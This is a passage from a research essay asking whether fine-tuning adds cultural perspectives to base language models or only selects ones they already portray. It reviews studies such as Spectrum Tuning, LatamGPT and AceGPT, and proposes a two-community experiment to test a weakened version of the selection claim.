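Spectrum Tuning, which trains base models on many sets of varied answers, gives a result that fits selection better. Given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, the tuned models predicted the next answer better than their base models did, although their training data came from other sources. For Gemma, the average loss fell from 1.50 to 1.36, but accuracy rose only from 42.1 to 42.6 percent. The loss would fall by the same amount if the base model had put 13 percent of its probability on text that isn't a valid answer and tuning had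 corrected only that. Sorensen and colleagues may therefore have taught the models the form of the task without adding knowledge about people.

Continued pretraining is the more obvious way to add content, since it can include any text a community has written. No study seems to have tested whether it gives a base model a cultural perspective the model lacked, and the nearest evidence is partial. LatamGPT improved on questions about its region, which shows new knowledge. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, training on 6,400 scripted news articles made Llama 2's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, which shows a change of stance. The test of AceGPT, the model adapted to Arabic, was inconclusive.

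Preference training is the least promising way to add a perspective, because standard preference data usually had little effect in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues and by Christian and colleagues.

### A version of the claim that survives

The strict selection claim is false, because fine-tuning can teach facts and stances that the base model lacked. A weaker claim fits the evidence so far:

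Fine-tuning of ordinary size can easily make a base model favour a perspective that it already portrays well. It can also teach the model the facts and stances in the examples, and combine knowledge already in the model. But it does little to correct how the model portrays a community on subjects that the examples don't cover.

The claim in the last sentence matters most to a national team, and it is also the least tested. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models had trouble with new survey questions, which is some evidence for it, but those models predicted percentages and didn't write as individuals.

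A direct test would use two communities, one that an audit found the base model portrays well given enough context, and one that it portrays badly whatever the context. Researchers would fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each community, using the same number of first-person texts about family and food. They would then compare each copy's output with survey answers and real writing from that community, both on those subjects and on others, such as courts and migration.

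| Community in the base model | Subjects in the examples | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare, but portrayed well | Large improvement | Large improvement |
| Portrayed badly | Some improvement | Little improvement |

These predictions follow from the surviving claim, which would be wrong if the model improved about as much on the other subjects for the badly portrayed community as for the well-portrayed one. That would mean a limited set of examples had taught the model a perspective that extends beyond them.

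The researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that a model fine-tuned on Cambodian letters might just start to answer as Thais would, since it already portrays them better. This would improve its score wherever Cambodians and Thais agree, so the comparison should focus on questions where the two groups differ. Pretraining a small model from scratch without any text by or about the community would be an even better test, because the researchers would know for certain what its training data left out.
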